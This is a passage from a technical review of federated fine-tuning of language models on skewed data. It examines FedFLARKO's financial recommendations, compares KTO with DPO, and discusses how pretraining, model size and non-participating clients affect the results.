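These answers are also unlikely to be independent. Without customer data, the prompt changes only with the date, so the model probably recommends much the same assets to everyone. Adding one popular share to its usual list could turn many misses into hits at once. The standard errors treat the 48 answers as independent, although the answers may include only a few different lists.

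The pooled and non-IID models may still have learned different things. Without either graph, the 4B model trained on pooled data reached a Prof@3 of 13%, three standard errors below the non-IID model's 40%. But this condition matters least to a bank, which always knows what its customers have bought. When given only the customer's trades, the two 4B models differed by no more than half a standard error on any of the three metrics.

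Spadea and Seneviratne report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would change with a different random seed. Their standard errors cover the choice of test answers but not the variation between training runs, which can be considerable in a federation because the institutions in the last rounds are chosen at random.

The lack of clear differences does not show that skew is harmless either. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of non-IID data on the 4B model's best Comb@3 runs from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 22. Combining the Comb@3 scores of all three models, in the setting where the customer's trades are given as input, narrows the interval to between a loss of 5 points and a gain of 7. Even this narrower interval assumes that the three models' results are independent, although they probably share test customers.

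The researchers would need about 2,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four percentage points. FAR-Trans probably has enough data for this, since around 650 of its customers made more than 100 trades each, and with 14 test dates these customers alone could provide up to 9,000 prompts. If both models answered the same prompts, the researchers could also compare them customer by customer, which would usually require fewer answers.

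### Missing answers

The number of scored answers ranges from about 40 to 210 across the study, and Spadea and Seneviratne do not explain why. It also varies between metrics in the same table row. For example, for the 1.7B model with both graphs and non-IID data, Pref@3 is based on 202 answers, Prof@3 on 211 and Comb@3 on 200.

The number of scored answers differs even between models of the same size. With the customer's trades as input, the 1.7B model has about 196 scored answers after non-IID training and about 137 after IID training. This suggests that the count depends on the trained model's output. For example, the evaluation software may have discarded answers that were not in the required format. The researchers may also have given larger models fewer prompts because they are slower, which would fit the low counts for the 4B model but would not explain the difference between the 1.7B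 models.

If so, the missing answers could reverse the published pattern. Suppose that every model received the same prompts and that each missing answer was a failure. It would then be fair to compare the number of correct answers, without dividing by the number scored. The 4B model would do slightly worse with non-IID data, with best results of 19 correct answers against 21 with IID data for Pref@3, 42 against 45 for Prof@3 and 17 against 18 for Comb@3. The smaller models would do better with non-IID data. Their best Comb@3 results would be 49 correct answers against 40 with IID data for the 1.7B model, and 59 against 53 for the 0.6B model.

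This is only one possible explanation, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing answers. Publishing the number of prompts and counting unusable answers as misses would settle the question. Unusable answers should count as misses because they leave customers without a recommendation they can use.

The 0.6B model's Pref@3 was only 3% with both graphs, compared with 35% with the customer's trades alone. Spadea and Seneviratne attribute this to the length of the prompt, which can exceed what Qwen3 normally handles. In their follow-up, *Parallel and Multi-Stage Knowledge Graph Retrieval for Behaviorally Aligned Financial Asset Recommendations*, they first selected the relevant parts of each graph. With these shorter prompts, the 0.6B model went from the worst performer to a competitive one. The original scores with both graphs are therefore weak evidence of how skew affects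 the smaller models.

### Do these customers want different things?

Skew can only harm the shared model if customers with different profiles need different recommendations. In FAR-Trans, the recommendations they need may differ little. Customers traded 321 assets, but Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues found that the 12 most popular account for more than half of all transactions. If customers of the savings bank and the private bank buy mostly the same shares, both banks' training will move the model in much the same direction.

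Experiments with simpler recommendation systems support this. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues compared how well 11 of them predicted customers' purchases, using nDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the right assets are near the top of the list. A random list scored 0.01, and a ranking by popularity, which is almost the same for everyone, scored 0.27. Only LightGCN, which looks for similarities in customers' purchases, did better, with 0.34. In a smaller comparison, *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation*, Unno, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) found that popularity predicted purchases best among the methods they tested.

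Similarly, in FedFLARKO, the 0.6B model's Comb@3 after non-IID training was 25% with the customer's trades and 27% with no data about the customer. The highest Comb@3 in the study, 37%, came from the 1.7B model trained on pooled data and tested with neither graph. These models could apparently do well by memorising a few popular shares. The 4B model benefited from the customer's trades, however, so individual histories contain some useful information.

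Unno, Maeda and colleagues (2026) found in *One Basket, Many Experts* that the recommendations that best match customers' behaviour are concentrated in a few assets with highly correlated returns. Answers on the same date are therefore likely to succeed or fail together on Prof@3, which is another reason to think the published standard errors are too small.

Risk labels may also be a poor guide to what people buy. *Fund2Persona* (2026) contains profiles based on FAR-Trans customers, one of whom has the cautious income label but made 272 trades across 20 assets and held only shares. This is a single example, so it does not show how common such customers are. If they are common, an institution with customers mostly labelled cautious could have very similar training data to one with customers mostly labelled aggressive.

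The prompt leaves out the three attributes, so skew in them can become concept shift if customers with different profiles want different things. Past trades often cannot make up for the missing attributes, because more than half of the customers in FAR-Trans made three trades or fewer in almost five years. Spadea and Seneviratne leave using these attributes in prompts to future work.

FAR-Trans is public, so researchers could measure the skew in this experiment by counting which assets each simulated institution's customers bought and calculating the Hellinger distance between every pair of institutions. They could do the same for the profitable purchases, which determine the labels. Spadea and Seneviratne report no such distances. If the distances are small, FedFLARKO compared two nearly IID federations, and similar scores would be expected.

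### Thirty-eight markets, one customer base

The customers in FAR-Trans are all Greek investors at the same bank. The dataset's 38 markets are where the assets trade. Many of the assets come from Greek markets, and the rest include German, Luxembourgish and American ones. Spadea and Seneviratne write that, because the dataset covers several markets, their results "should generalize to the other datasets and markets". But a Greek customer's purchase of a German share does not show what customers in Germany would buy, or how German taxes would affect the right advice.

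Because all 20 institutions draw on the same bank's customers, a model could learn that a certain Greek share is popular and do well at all of them. The same knowledge could make its recommendations worse at a bank in another country, where few customers have heard of that share.

Spadea and Seneviratne could still have tested whether the model works for new institutions of the same kind by excluding a few of the 20 from training and scoring the model on their customers, but they did not. They report one score over all test customers instead of a score for each institution, so readers also can't tell whether the model served any institution badly.

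The experiment does test a change over time. Prices in the test period reflect the war in Ukraine, which began after the training data ended. A model that had only memorised which shares rose in 2020 and 2021 could have failed badly on Prof@3 in 2022. But the results cannot separate performance on new customers from performance on old ones, because the paper does not report how many test customers had also supplied training examples.

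### KTO on lopsided data

Spadea and Seneviratne chose KTO partly because of their earlier comparison of it with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO requires a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, while KTO needs only one labelled answer at a time, which banks can collect more easily. In *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), they compared the two by fine-tuning Alpaca-7B on real chatbot conversations, with each user as a client, and tried seven ways of combining the updates, including FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD.

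They trained with KTO twice. In one version, every example stayed with its original user. In the other, they shuffled the examples across clients without changing how many each client had. The shuffled version is close to an IID control because only quantity skew remains, but shuffling also sends the good and bad answers to a prompt to different clients. The table averages the scores over the seven methods.

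| Test | DPO, original clients | KTO, original clients | KTO, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.03 | 8.39 | 8.25 |
| Vicuna (following instructions, out of 10) | 7.86 | 8.33 | 8.31 |
| AdvBench (safety, out of 100) | 11.81 | 13.90 | 14.73 |
| MMLU (knowledge, out of 100) | 27.79 | 29.45 | 30.72 |

The MMLU results come from Spadea's later doctoral paper, *Enhancing Recommendation Systems Using Large Language Models and Personalized Knowledge Graphs*. With the original clients, KTO beat DPO in 27 of the 28 combinations of method and test, which is good evidence that it worked better on this data. The effect of shuffling is much less clear. It lowered the average on two tests and raised it on the other two, and KTO did better with the original clients in 18 of the 28 combinations. Most of the gain on MMLU comes from FedAvgM, which adds momentum to FedAvg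 and rose from 25.6 to 33.6. Without it, the averages are 30.1 and 30.2.

The experiment cannot support Spadea's conclusion that KTO is "more resilient to lopsided data distributions". That would require showing that KTO loses less than DPO as data become more skewed, but there is no DPO result on the shuffled data, because shuffling separates the pairs that DPO needs. Spadea also counts KTO's good scores after shuffling as evidence of robustness, but shuffling makes the clients more alike, which makes skew less of a problem. It may make training harder in another way, since a client no longer has both answers to a prompt.

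The same researchers have since applied KTO to people with naturally different tastes. In *Federated Personal Knowledge Graph Completion with Lightweight Large Language Models*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2026) trained Qwen3 models on users' conversations to recommend films. Each of the 355 users was a separate client, and the amount of data varied widely between them. With the 4B model, the F1 score was 0.244 after federated training, 0.199 after training on pooled data and 0.025 for models trained on a single user's data. F1 combines the share of recommendations that were correct with the share of correct films that the model found.

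As in FedFLARKO, the 4B model did better when trained across the federation than on pooled data. It recommended fewer wrong films but missed more of the right ones. The experiment had no IID control, so it cannot show whether the differences between users helped or harmed the model. If the server picked four clients at random each round, almost a quarter of the users would never have taken part in training over the 128 rounds, but the results don't include a separate score for them.

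Collaboration was essential in this case. The single-user models scored very low because one person's history contains few films that the person has not already seen. A bank has thousands of customers, so a model trained on its data alone can use some customers' purchases to make recommendations to others. The bank therefore has less to gain from the federation than a single film viewer does, and even a moderate loss from skew could make the shared model worse than the bank's own.

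## Measured losses from skew, and the part played by pretraining and model size

A bank with a good model of its own gains little from a federation if skew costs the shared model several points. Other experiments measure such losses more precisely than FedFLARKO could, but a statement like "federated training lost two points" can refer to any of three comparisons:

- Non-IID against IID federated training gives the cost of skew.
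- Federated against centralised training, in which one machine trains on the pooled data, gives the combined cost of skew and of federating at all.
- Federated training against training alone gives the benefit of joining.

If $S$ is the score of each model on the same test, the gap to centralised training splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{pooled}} - S_{\text{skewed}} = (S_{\text{pooled}} - S_{\text{IID}}) + (S_{\text{IID}} - S_{\text{skewed}})$$

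The first bracket is the performance lost by federating without skew, and the second is the performance lost to skew. The first can be negative, because averaging several models removes some of the random error in each. An experiment without an IID control therefore can't give even an upper limit on the performance lost to skew.

The prefix-tuning experiments with GPT-2 Medium by Ye and colleagues come close to supplying all the terms. The researchers scored the model's sentences with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. These are the scores on DART, the broader of the two datasets:

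| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Centralised, on pooled data | 46.4 |
| Federated, IID | 45.6 |
| Federated, 80% of each client's data from one source | 44.4 |
| One client alone (average of ten) | 40.9 |

Federated training on skewed data scored 2.1 points below centralised training, of which 0.9 points were due to federating and 1.2 to skew. With IID data, joining the federation raised the average client's score by 4.7 points.

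The benefit under skew is harder to judge from the table because the ten clients that trained alone probably all held IID data, as their scores fell between 39.7 and 41.5. A client whose data came mostly from one source would do worse alone on this mixed test, but perhaps better on data from that source. A bank deciding whether to join needs the score on its own customers' data, but most of the experiments below report only a score on a shared test set.

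### Five simulated institutions in a vendor's benchmark

*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, a benchmark by the vendor Sherpa.ai, compares federated training with centralised training and with each institution training alone. All the training ran on Sherpa.ai's own federated learning platform. In federated training, five simulated institutions each made one pass through their data in each of four rounds. The centralised model and the institutions training alone also made four passes. The table gives percentage accuracy with LoRA adapters for the strongest medical model, and for a general model on two financial sentiment tests.

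| Test | Model | One institution alone (average) | Federated | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | II-Medical-8B | 65.9 | 71.4 | 74.0 |
| MedMCQA | II-Medical-8B | 59.3 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| Financial PhraseBank | Qwen3-8B | 69.1 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| FiQA-SA | Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 90.2 | 91.5 |

The other models show a similar pattern. Averaged over all the benchmark's LoRA-trained models, federated training scored 0.7 points lower than centralised training on MedQA, 2.2 lower on MedMCQA and 2.1 lower on Financial PhraseBank. On FiQA-SA it scored 0.4 points higher.

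These gaps do not measure the loss caused by skew, because the benchmark has no IID control. On the medical tests, the skew also affected only which letter was the correct answer.

All runs used a single random seed, and some of the differences are clearly noise. FineMedLM-o1, another medical model, lost 12 points on MedMCQA, from 64.6% with centralised training to 52.7% with federated training. With QLoRA, which trains the same kind of adapter on a compressed copy of the model, it lost only 2.5 points. The FiQA-SA scores are consistent with a test set of 234 texts, so the 1.3-point gap in the table amounts to three texts.

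Joining federated training appears to add 17 points on Financial PhraseBank and 25 on FiQA-SA, but much of that gain probably comes from how the benchmark tests institutions that train alone. Each has a lopsided mix of positive, neutral and negative texts, so its model learns to favour the most common label and is then tested on a different mix. That bias might do no harm on the institution's own future texts.

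The results with IA3, a third fine-tuning method, support this explanation. IA3 only rescales some of the model's internal signals, so it trains far fewer parameters than LoRA and has less capacity to absorb a local bias. With centralised training, LoRA outperformed IA3 in all 14 combinations of model and financial test. When institutions trained alone, IA3 did better than LoRA in 11 of the 14. For Gemma-3-4B on FiQA-SA, an institution training alone scored 71.1% with LoRA and 85.6% with IA3, while the federation scored 88.0% with LoRA. The gain from joining the federation was therefore 17 points over training alone with LoRA, but only 2.4 points over training alone with IA3.

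An institution could also give its rare labels more weight during training, without extra expense or partners. A fair estimate of the benefit of joining would compare the federated model with the best model the institution can build alone, testing both on that institution's own data.

### Experiments that vary only the skew

Three sets of experiments repeat the same federated training with IID and skewed data.

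Liu and colleagues used 80 small computers as clients. One of their tasks was QQP, in which the model decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-large, a language model with 430 million parameters, first with IID data and then with a Dirichlet partition over the labels at $\alpha = 0.1$. On the skewed data, standard federated LoRA lost 4.9 points of accuracy, and three improved versions of LoRA lost between 3.2 and 3.7 points. HierFedLoRA, their own method of averaging within nearly IID groups, lost 2.7 points.

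This is a severe test because QQP has only two labels, "same" and "different", and at $\alpha = 0.1$ most clients see almost entirely one of them. If the clients held equal shares, each had about 4,500 examples and took more than 1,100 training steps before each round of averaging. A client could learn to give every example the same answer in that time, but the averaged model lost only about five points.

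Part of the loss from skew can come from slower training, and this part shrinks as training continues. On QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, standard LoRA was 5.2 points behind HierFedLoRA after 15,000 seconds of training on skewed data and 4.2 points behind at the end.

Ye and colleagues tested three levels of skew. On DART, most of the loss appeared at the mildest level. The score with prefix-tuning fell from 45.6 to 44.8 when 40% of each client's data came from one source, then to 44.5 at 60% and 44.4 at 80%. Skew lowered the score more on E2E, the dataset of restaurant descriptions, from 68.9 with IID data to 66.1 when 60% of a client's examples described one cuisine.

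On E2E, clients that trained alone, each apparently on an IID tenth of the data, scored 65.3 on average, and the best scored 67.1. At 60% skew, the federation therefore scored less than a point above the average client with balanced data, and below the best one. The private bank and the online broker may still need partners to learn about customers they rarely see. A large retail bank with every kind of customer has less to learn from partners, and skew in the federation could remove most of the benefit of the extra data.

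The cost of skew also depended heavily on which part of the model the clients trained. On DART at 80% skew, Ye and colleagues measured these losses:

| Method | IID | 80% skew | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | 45.6 | 44.4 | 1.2 |
| Distillation into a smaller model | 31.1 | 29.1 | 2.1 |
| Small extra layers inside the model | 32.2 | 23.1 | 9.1 |

The model, data and division among clients were the same in all three rows, except that distillation trains a separate small model to imitate the large one. The extra layers and the prefix network each had 25 million trainable parameters, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference. But the extra layers were already 13 points behind prefix-tuning with IID data, and their training stopped after 7 passes, compared with 21 for prefix-tuning. Poor settings may have made them unusually fragile, so the nine points are weak evidence about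 well-tuned adapters.

The largest model with an IID control is Llama 3-8B. In the experiment described earlier, ten clients trained it one block at a time on mathematics problems from several collections, and a Dirichlet draw divided each collection unevenly among the clients. The model solved 56.1% of the GSM8K problems after IID training, 55.9% at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 54.7% at $\alpha = 0.01$, where each collection goes almost entirely to one client.

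The 1.5-point loss from extreme skew is about a third of the 4.6 points that fine-tuning had added to the starting score of 51.6%. However, the loss amounts to only about 20 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, based on one run of each kind, so chance could account for much of it.

The table collects the losses. Scores are percentages of correct answers unless it says otherwise.

| Test | Model | What differed between clients | IID | Skewed | Loss |
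|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, standard LoRA (Liu and colleagues) | DeBERTa-large, 430M | Labels, $\alpha = 0.1$ | not given | not given | 4.9 |
| QQP, HierFedLoRA (same study) | DeBERTa-large, 430M | Labels, $\alpha = 0.1$ | not given | not given | 2.7 |
| MNLI, standard LoRA (same study) | DeBERTa-large, 430M | Labels, $\alpha = 0.1$ | at least 85.6 | 83.4 | at least 2.2 |
| E2E, BLEU (Ye and colleagues) | GPT-2 Medium, 345M | Cuisine, 60% | 68.9 | 66.1 | 2.9 |
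| DART, BLEU (same study) | GPT-2 Medium, 345M | Source of the data, 80% | 45.6 | 44.4 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, one block at a time | Llama 3, 8B | Problem collection, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 56.1 | 55.9 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K, one block at a time | Llama 3, 8B | Problem collection, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 56.1 | 54.7 | 1.5 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | Llama 3, 8B | Topic of the text, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 5.21 | 5.14 | 0.07 |

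Skew lowered performance in all the experiments, usually by anywhere from almost nothing to five points. In Peng and colleagues' results, described earlier, the loss reached about eight points for some versions of LoRA.

The losses also shrink towards the bottom of the table, where the model is largest, but the kind of skew changes too. Liu and colleagues divided the data by label, which trains the clients' models to behave in conflicting ways. The mathematics clients held different kinds of problems, and a single model can learn to solve them all. The kind of skew could therefore explain the smaller losses even if model size had no effect.

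A consortium of banks probably lies between these cases. The savings bank's customers mostly buy bonds and the broker's mostly buy shares, which resembles a split by label. But a customer's history usually contains some clues to which product suits them, just as the wording of a mathematics problem contains clues to the method it needs.

### Clients that are real people or offices

The clients in *FedLLM-Bench* are real users. The paper fine-tunes Llama2-7B with LoRA on three of its datasets, which contain instructions or conversations, and compares several federated methods with training on data from one or two randomly chosen clients.

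Federated training usually scored higher than local training, in which each client uses only its own data. On WildChat, a set of conversations between 100 users and ChatGPT, GPT-4 graded answers to single questions at 5.9 out of 10 after FedAvg and 4.5 after local training. On questions from 237 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the average over three tests was 5.5 with FedAvg and 5.0 with local training. These users had only 26 examples each on average, so almost any way of sharing data would have helped them.

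The multilingual dataset, Aya, is closer to the consortium's situation. Its 38 clients are people who wrote instructions and answers in different languages. The table compares FedAvg with a client that trained alone in the test language, again using GPT-4's grades out of 10.

| Language | Alone | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| Chinese | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| English | 7.20 | 8.00 |
| French | 4.20 | 5.35 |
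| Portuguese | 3.85 | 4.95 |
| Russian | 4.50 | 5.65 |
| Spanish | 5.55 | 5.50 |
| Telugu | 1.25 | 2.00 |

Federated training improved the grades for six languages, but not for Arabic or Spanish. Almost all the grades are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each language had only about 20 test prompts, so small differences mean little. The larger gains in French, Portuguese and Russian are more credible, though each depends on which single client was chosen for the comparison.

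A fourth experiment used 747 users' preferences between pairs of answers to train Alpaca-7B. When a client trained alone, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 40.4 to 38.3. With FedAvg, it fell only to 39.7. Averaging may have cancelled some changes specific to one user and kept the model closer to what it had learned in pretraining.

Jimenez-Gutierrez, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *GuidaPA*, built a chatbot from the documentation of two online services of an Italian ministry. One service handles radio broadcasters' fees and declarations, and the other handles authorisations for telephone and internet networks. Each service was a client, so the differences between them are those of real institutions with related but separate work. The chatbot's answers had these scores, which all measure overlap with a reference answer:

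| Model | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.5 | 27.0 | 41.8 |
| Federated | 61.1 | 45.0 | 63.9 |
| Centralised | 62.2 | 50.9 | 64.2 |

The federation achieved most of the improvement, but it was almost six points behind on BLEU-4, which depends more on exact wording. This study also had no IID control. The two services supplied only 77 questions and answers, and about 15 formed the test set, so one answer can change a score by several points. The clients were also similar, since both sets of documents are in formal Italian and follow shared administrative rules. The researchers present the result as evidence of feasibility on a small scale.

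The models' separate scores for the two services are more informative than the average. Two versions of an Italian model, Cerbero-7B, both had an average ROUGE-1 of 61.1 after federated training. One scored 68.9 on the broadcasting service and 52.8 on the telecommunications service, while the other scored 62.6 and 59.5. A consortium that compared only the averages would rate them equally, but the telecommunications office would have a strong reason to prefer the second.

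### Why a pretrained start reduces the damage

Skew degrades fine-tuned language models less than it degraded many earlier models. In the experiments with small image networks described earlier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 23 points at the highest level of skew. The tasks are too different to compare that loss directly with those of language models. However, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Begin?*, tested the effect of pretraining directly by training the same networks from both random and pretrained weights. They used two image datasets and two collections of online posts, with both IID and skewed clients.

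The pretrained networks reached higher accuracy, and the gap between IID and skewed training was much smaller for them. On CIFAR-10, they could make more local passes per round without losing final accuracy, whereas the extra passes lowered the accuracy of networks that started from random weights.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the updates that clients sent to the server. If client $i$ sends the change $\Delta_i$, the diversity of the updates is

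$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2}{\bigl\lVert \sum_i \Delta_i \bigr\rVert^2}.$$

This measure is 0.1 when ten clients send identical updates, and 1 when their updates have equal length but are at right angles. When training started from random weights, the clients' updates were almost at right angles, so each client's progress did little for the others. The updates were much more alike when training started from pretrained weights.

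A second cause is the shape of the loss. The researchers measured its greatest curvature at the start of training, meaning the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Pretraining lowered this value from 4,843 to 662 on CIFAR-10 images, but the effect was weaker on text, where the value fell from 1,310 to 647 on Reddit posts and from 185 to 151 on Stack Overflow posts.

The earlier example with two banks and one weight shows why lower curvature helps. With five local steps of size 0.1, FedAvg settled at 2.68 instead of the joint optimum of 3. If both banks' losses were ten times flatter, the same steps would act like steps one tenth the size on the original losses, and FedAvg would settle at 2.97. Training would normally take longer on flatter losses, but in the networks studied, the pretrained weights also started closer to their final values.

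Pretraining also helps explain why FedProx and SCAFFOLD gain so little with language models. Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser mattered less from a pretrained start, because there was less drift to correct. *FedLLM-Bench* attributes FedAvg's good results in its experiments both to pretraining and to short local training of about ten steps per round.

Later studies give less support to a 2022 recommendation from Nguyen and colleagues, who got consistently good results when the server used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. In the robot experiments of *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed*, server-side Adam lowered one model's success rate from 97.5% to 96.25%, and in *FedLLM-Bench* it was no better than plain FedAvg on most tests. The clients in the robot study already used AdamW locally, which may leave less for the server to adjust.

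Pretraining cannot resolve concept shift when nothing in the prompt indicates it, but it can help a model use clues in the prompt, such as the name of a local fund.

### Do larger models lose less?

Skew might harm larger models less because they have more capacity to learn separate rules for different customers. FedFLARKO's 4B model scored higher with non-IID than with IID data, which seemed to fit this idea, but the differences on its main comparisons were well within what chance could produce.

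The robot study, from September 2026, appears to support the idea more strongly. Its three models control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The researchers divided 40 simulated tasks among eight clients, five to each with no overlap, and tested the final model on all 40. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Data used in pretraining | Centralised | Federated |
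|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3.2 billion | Over 10,000 hours of robot data | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | Thousands of hours of robot data, simulation and human video | 96.75 | 91.0 |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | About 100 hours of robot data | 90.0 | 75.25 |

The smallest model lost almost 15 points, but it was also pretrained on about a hundredth as much robot data as the best model. Size and pretraining changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining. They say a weakly pretrained model has to change a lot to learn its five tasks, so the clients' models move far apart and their average performs poorly.

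The results for the two large models support the view that size alone does not determine the loss from skew. The models have nearly the same number of parameters, but one matched centralised training and the other lost almost six points. They also differ in design, and the clients trained all of π0.5 but only the part of GR00T that controls movement.

This experiment also lacked an IID control, so the gaps include any loss from federated training itself, not only the loss from skew. The gaps may also be slightly too small, because each federated score is the best of several that the researchers measured on the same 400 trials during training. For π0.5, whose two scores differ by half a point, this selection could determine which is higher.

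Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning made no difference to π0.5's final score, but it lowered GR00T's from 91% to 87% and SmolVLA's from 75.25% to 55.25%. This fits the pretraining explanation, because a small adapter limits how much a model can change and a weakly pretrained model needs to change more. But without a centralised model trained with LoRA for comparison, it is unclear whether SmolVLA's adapters failed because of the averaging or would have been too small even in centralised training.

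The next table uses results from the Sherpa.ai benchmark to compare three sizes of Qwen. It shows how many points federated training lost relative to centralised training with LoRA. A negative number means that federated training did better.

| Test | 1.5 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −2.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| MedMCQA | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
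| FiQA-SA | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Only on Financial PhraseBank did losses shrink steadily as model size grew, as expected. All three sizes reached about 87% on that test with centralised training, so the difference arose in federated training. With QLoRA, however, the losses on it were 1.9, 2.7 and 0.5 points, which is not a steady decline. On MedQA and FiQA-SA, the larger models lost slightly more. The smallest model also belongs to an older generation, Qwen2.5, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with that of changes in pretraining.

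Ye and colleagues also compared model sizes, but apparently only with IID data. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, scored about one BLEU point higher than GPT-2 Medium on both datasets. Llama-3.2, with one billion parameters, scored lower than both GPT-2 models, and the researchers suggest that its pretraining on ordinary prose was a poor match for the task. A larger model can therefore start at a disadvantage, and a higher score with IID data does not mean that a model will lose less from skew.

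Researchers could isolate the effect of size by taking a family of models pretrained on the same text and training each size several times with IID and skewed clients. They could isolate the effect of pretraining by keeping the size fixed and starting the federation from checkpoints from different stages of one model's pretraining. Without such tests, the evidence is better for an effect of pretraining than for an effect of size.

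Strong pretraining also did not prevent a drop in the robot models' performance once the clients were physical sites. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, which had matched centralised training in simulation, to stack coloured cubes with real robot arms. With two sites, it succeeded in 55.0% of trials after federated training and 70.8% after centralised training. In a separate experiment with three sites, the rates were 43.3% and 67.8%.

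The federated model usually reached for the right cube but failed to grip or stack it properly. The sites all used the same type of arm but calibrated it differently. At two of the sites, the recorded positions of one wrist joint were about 100 degrees apart on average and did not overlap. The researchers think these calibration differences are the likely cause of the failures, though the sites also differed in lighting, camera position and the habits of the people who guided the arms.

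This resembles concept shift, because the same picture and instruction can require different commands at different sites.

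## Whether the shared model works for institutions and markets that did not train it

All the sites in the robot experiments had helped to train the shared model. A bank that buys a model it did not help train may have customers unlike those of any participant. To find out how well the model works for such a bank, researchers have to test it on clients that took no part in training.

### Two gaps and a three-way split

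Let $F_k(w)$ be the model's average loss on bank $k$'s training examples, as before, and let $L_k(w)$ be its expected loss on new customers of the same bank. Let $L(w)$ be the expected loss on a customer of a bank drawn at random from the whole population of banks. With $K$ participating banks of equal weight,

$$L(w) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_k(w) = \underbrace{L(w) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k L_k(w)}_{\text{participation gap}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \bigl(L_k(w) - F_k(w)\bigr)}_{\text{out-of-sample gap}}.$$

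The out-of-sample gap arises because the model is partly fitted to individual training records, and the participation gap because the participating banks are not representative of all banks.

Yuan and colleagues use a three-way split to estimate the out-of-sample gap and the participation gap. They first exclude some of the clients, for example 20%, from training. They then withhold some of each remaining client's data, again perhaps 20%, and train on the rest. With 20 banks, four would stay out entirely and 16 would train on 80% of their records. The drop in performance from the training data to the participants' withheld data is the estimate of the out-of-sample gap, and the further drop from there to the four excluded banks' data is the estimate of the participation gap.

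Most researchers make only one of these two divisions. If they only withhold data from each client, they have no outsiders to test, and if they only withhold clients, they can't separate the two gaps. On CIFAR-100, which contains 100 classes of photographs, the model of Yuan and colleagues scored 99.8% on training data, 57.2% on participants' unseen data and 54.2% on outsiders' data. A researcher who had only withheld clients would have found a drop of 45.6 points and might have attributed it to differences between clients, which account for only 3.0 points.

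### The gaps on small models

Yuan and colleagues measured the participation gap on six tasks, using networks far smaller than today's language models. The two CIFAR tasks use artificial clients created with their semantic partition, and the other four use real writers, characters or users. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Participants' unseen data | Outsiders | Participation gap | Gap with centralised training |
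|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Handwritten digits and letters | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The gap was only 0.3 points on the two text tasks and between 0.7 and 3.0 points on the four image tasks. Training on pooled data did not remove the gap, which was slightly larger on four of the six tasks. The cause is therefore the absence of the outsiders' data, so a consortium could not close the gap by pooling its own records.

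The gap can be much larger for some clients than the average suggests. On the handwritten digits, even the participating client at the fifth percentile had a perfect score, while the non-participating client at the fifth percentile scored 91.7%. One error in 12 digits would give that score, so it is weak evidence about any single writer. On CIFAR-100 and Stack Overflow, the fifth percentiles of the two groups were within half a point of each other.

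Accuracy for outsiders rose as more clients trained, but so did the total amount of data. To separate the two effects, Yuan and colleagues fixed the total on the digits task and varied only how many writers supplied it. The splits ranged from 5% of the writers contributing 128 examples each to 80% contributing 8 each. Spreading the data over more writers improved accuracy both for outsiders and on the participants' own unseen digits.

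By the same logic, 10,000 records from a fourth bank may help outsiders more than another 10,000 from the savings bank, because the fourth bank has kinds of customers that the savings bank lacks. However, the experiment is more like a federation of phones than a federation of a few institutions, each of which already has varied data.

### What the theory promises a newcomer

Hu, Li and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Federated Learning*, prove a limit on the loss for clients that did not train. They assume that $m$ clients are independent draws from one population, and that each has $n$ examples drawn independently from its own distribution. The loss lies between 0 and $b$, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the family of models can fit. Let $\hat h$ be the model with the lowest training loss and $h^*$ the best single model for the whole population.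 With a probability of at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$L(\hat h) - L(h^*) \le c_1 b\sqrt{\frac{d}{mn}} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2mn}} + c_2 b\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

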